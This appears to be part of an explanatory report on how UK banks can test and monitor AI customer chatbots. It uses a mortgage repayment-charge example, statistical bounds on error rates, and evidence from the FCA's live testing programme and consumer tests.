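The examples draw partly on AI Live Testing, a programme in which the FCA works with firms that are ready to use AI with real customers. The FCA's *FS25/5* (2025) set out plans for two groups of about five to ten firms each. The first started in October 2025, and the second was due to start testing in April 2026. Mortgage Soup's *FCA begins live testing programme to guide safe use of AI* names the first group's seven members, which include NatWest, Monzo and Santander. They brought tools for settling debts, giving financial advice, helping customers decide what to spend and save, and handling complaints. The programme covers governance, evaluation methods and monitoring in live use, with technical help from the company Advai.

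The FCA has not yet published the programme's results. It plans an evaluation report for the first quarter of 2027. That report should be the best official evidence so far on how British banks test such systems, but it may not give comparable error rates, because few firms are taking part and their tools do different jobs. The participants are also probably better prepared than most firms, since they volunteered to let a regulator observe them.

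### A test plan for the mortgage question

None of these documents includes a set of test questions, so a bank has to write its own. The customer in the running example owes £200,000, can repay 10% free and pays 2% on the rest, a charge of £3,600. Asking the chatbot for that charge only once, in one wording, would show very little. The bank should also test the whole system, as Hong Kong's securities regulator expects of the firms it licenses, and not just the language model.

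| What the test changes | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "come into some money, whats the damage if i clear the house" | £3,600 |
| A false assumption | "Half of it is free, so what do I pay on the other half?" | Corrects the customer, then gives £3,600 |
| A missing fact | "What would it cost to pay off my mortgage?", from someone with two | Asks which one |
| The balance | £187,450 | £3,374.10 |
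| The tariff | The test copy charges 3% | £5,400 |
| No tariff | Testers remove it from the index | Refuses and offers other help |
| Two tariffs | Testers leave last year's in the index | £3,600 |

The test with the altered tariff is the most revealing. If the chatbot still answers £3,600 when the test copy lists a 3% charge, it is getting the figure from somewhere other than the tariff and will be wrong when the real tariff changes. An ordinary test would miss this fault because the figure is correct until then. The test that leaves last year's tariff in place checks for the opposite fault, in which the chatbot follows the wrong document.

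Some errors appear only occasionally, so the bank should ask each question many times, using the same settings as the live service. An error that occurs in 1% of replies has only a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. Testers should also try longer conversations. For example, a customer might ask about repaying everything, then about repaying half, and then ask for the first figure again.

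The bank then needs a way to score the replies. Counting errors treats "Repayment is free" and "£4,000" as equally bad, but the first leaves the customer £3,600 short and the second overstates the charge by £400. A simple alternative is to record how many pounds each reply is out by and take the average. Suppose the bank tests two versions of its chatbot 1,000 times each:

| | Version A | Version B |
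|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20, all "£4,000" | 5, all "Repayment is free" |
| Error rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Average error per answer | £8 | £18 |

Version B makes a quarter as many mistakes as Version A but misstates the charge by more than twice as much in total. If these results were typical, a bank that ranked the two by error rate would choose the more harmful one. But five errors are too few to be sure. The 95% range for the average is about £6 to £42 for Version B and £5 to £12 for Version A, so the bank would need more tests before choosing.

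Pounds are also an imperfect measure of harm. A £3,600 surprise that a customer with large savings can absorb may be too much for one who has already promised the money to a house seller. The bank could give extra weight to errors that affect more vulnerable customers, but it should fix the weights before it sees the results. Otherwise the developers can argue afterwards that the errors they found were harmless.

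### What a clean test result proves

Suppose the chatbot gets every answer right. A clean sample of 1,000 answers could still hide an error rate of 0.3%, and the same calculation works for any large number of independent tests, *n*. The 95% upper limit on the error rate, *p*, is about

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

A run of 3,000 tests with no errors supports an error rate below 0.1%. If the chatbot gives a million answers, up to 1,000 could still be wrong. To support a rate below one in a million, the bank would need three million tests with no errors. At three minutes per answer, staff would need 150 hours to mark 3,000 and 150,000 hours to mark three million.

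Each error the bank finds raises the number of tests it needs to support the same rate of 0.1%.

| Errors found | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

A bank that insists on no errors will sometimes reject a good chatbot. A chatbot that is wrong once in 10,000 answers has about a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000 tests. If the bank then corrects the fault and runs the same 3,000 questions again, a clean result proves much less, because the developers have adjusted the chatbot to those questions. Fresh questions help, but each new attempt still gives the chatbot another chance to pass by luck. A chatbot with a true error rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing any one test of this kind and a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

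The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, but rewordings of the same question are not. If the bank writes 100 questions and words each of them 30 ways, it has 3,000 tests, but a chatbot that misunderstands one version will often misunderstand the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each question and *ρ* is the correlation between their results, from 0 to 1. If *ρ* is 0.2, the 3,000 tests are worth about 440 independent ones, and the upper limit on the rate rises to 0.7%. If the versions always succeed or fail together, the tests are worth 100 and the limit is 3%.

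Testing each customer group separately also weakens the conclusion the bank can draw about each one. If the bank divides 3,000 tests among ten groups, each group gets 300, and finding no errors in those 300 supports an error rate below 1% for that group.

Whoever marks the answers can also make mistakes. If the marker notices only half the errors, finding none in 3,000 answers supports an error rate below 0.2%, not 0.1%. This is a risk when another language model does the marking, since ByteDance's marking model agreed with experts only 82.6% of the time. For a repayment charge, the bank can avoid most of this problem by using an ordinary program to compare the chatbot's figure with the correct one.

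### Unrepresentative questions and later updates

The 3/*n* limit applies only to questions like the ones in the test. Bank staff tend to write clear questions about situations they know, while customers ask about divorces, half-remembered letters and mortgages from banks that no longer exist. Suppose the chatbot is wrong on 0.02% of ordinary questions and 2% of unusual ones. If the test contains only ordinary questions, the chatbot has a 55% chance of answering 3,000 of them without an error, which would put the limit at 0.1%. But if unusual questions make up 10% of real use, its true error rate is about 0.22%, more than double that limit, or some 2,200 wrong answers in a million.

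The best test questions are a random sample of what customers really ask, with personal details removed. Before launch, the bank has no chatbot conversations to sample, but it can use call recordings and searches on its website, although people speak to a clerk differently from how they type to a machine. It could also have the chatbot answer real enquiries for a few weeks, with only testers seeing its answers while staff reply to customers as usual. A random sample will include few of the rare questions where a wrong answer would be expensive, so the bank should test extra examples of those and report the results separately.

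A test result also applies to only one version of the system. Changing the model, the bank's instructions, the search software or the documents can change the answers, and a supplier may update a model without renaming it. The bank could repeat all 3,000 tests after every change, but it is more likely to run a short set of perhaps 300. If the chatbot passes them all, the results show that nothing has gone badly wrong, but they support only the claim that the new version's error rate is below 1%. If the bank relies on short tests, it no longer has direct evidence for the 0.1% figure after the first update, though its managers may still quote it.

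The bank can reduce this problem by using a fixed version of the model, where the supplier offers one, and choosing when to move to the next. It should also test the chatbot again for each new use. The US agencies warn that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk, and passing a test on card fees doesn't show that a chatbot can answer questions about mortgages.

### Monitoring after launch

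Once customers are using the chatbot, the bank can review a random sample of real conversations, which largely solves the problem of unrepresentative questions. Suppose the chatbot gives a million answers a month and staff check 1% of them, or about 333 a day. At an error rate of 0.1%, they will find two or three errors a week. If a faulty update raises the rate to 0.5%, they will find about 12, which should be enough for them to notice the problem within the week. By then, about 1,170 customers will have received a wrong answer.

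A random sample provides much weaker evidence about any one kind of question. If one question in 100 is about early repayment, staff will see only 100 such answers a month, and finding no errors in them supports only the conclusion that the error rate for those answers is below 3%. The bank gets better protection for the same amount of work if staff review a larger share of the questions where a wrong answer could be expensive and a smaller share of those about opening hours.

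The bank can detect some faults faster by asking the live chatbot the mortgage question every hour from a dummy account with a known balance. If somebody loads last year's tariff at noon, the answer will probably change to £1,800 by one o'clock. This costs almost nothing, but it covers only the questions on the list.

Monitoring is useful only if the bank has decided how it will respond to a bad result. It could set an error rate at which it switches off answers about charges and sends customers to the tariff or to staff. It may also have to tell its regulator. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said in October 2026 that major incident reporting should cover significant AI failures and near misses, EconoTimes reported. Stopping 5,000 wrong answers with a checker that the bank had nearly left switched off might well count as a near miss.

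### Independent tests on money questions

Tests by outsiders have mostly covered public assistants such as ChatGPT. In November 2025 the British consumer group Which? published a test of six AI tools on 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights. Its experts scored Perplexity highest overall, at 71%, and Meta AI lowest, at 55%. ChatGPT scored 64%. One question asked how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000, a deliberate mistake, since the limit on these tax-free savings was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both missed it. A bank's chatbot could likewise fail to correct the mortgage customer who believes that half the loan is free to repay.

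The experts also marked qualities such as clarity and usefulness, so the scores are not error rates. The test had only 40 questions, and only some were about money. Even 40 correct answers would show only that a tool's error rate was probably below about 7%. Several of the companies behind these tools have since released newer models, so the scores are a poor guide to how the assistants perform now.

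Results for public assistants don't show whether a bank's own chatbot would do better or worse. A public assistant has to find the right rule on the internet, while a bank's chatbot should be given the right tariff. But the bank's chatbot may use a smaller and cheaper model, and it answers questions about individual accounts, which the public tests leave out. Customers may not distinguish between the two. In an FCA survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who invested or were considering it, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that financial information generated by AI was regulated, according to EconoTimes. The best-known tests cover general-purpose assistants, which are outside the FCA's remit.

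There is very little comparable evidence on the chatbots that banks run. The rates published for Ryt AI, T-Tech and the Korean financial chatbot all came from people connected with those services, and each rate measures something different. Neither the FinRAG-12B study nor the Hong Kong sandbox report gave an error rate for live answers, and Shi and colleagues tested AI agents in a simulated bank.

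Banks have understandable reasons for keeping their results private. An error rate of 0.5% would look bad beside a competitor's 0.1%, even if the competitor counted only invented facts and ignored omissions. A published rate could also help a customer's lawyer show that the bank knew its chatbot made mistakes. Neither reason applies to outsiders, who could do much of the testing cheaply. A consumer group could put 300 questions about published charges to the chatbot on each large bank's website and compare the answers with that day's tariff. If a chatbot got 2% of these questions wrong, the group would expect to find about six errors and have a 99.8% chance of finding at least one.
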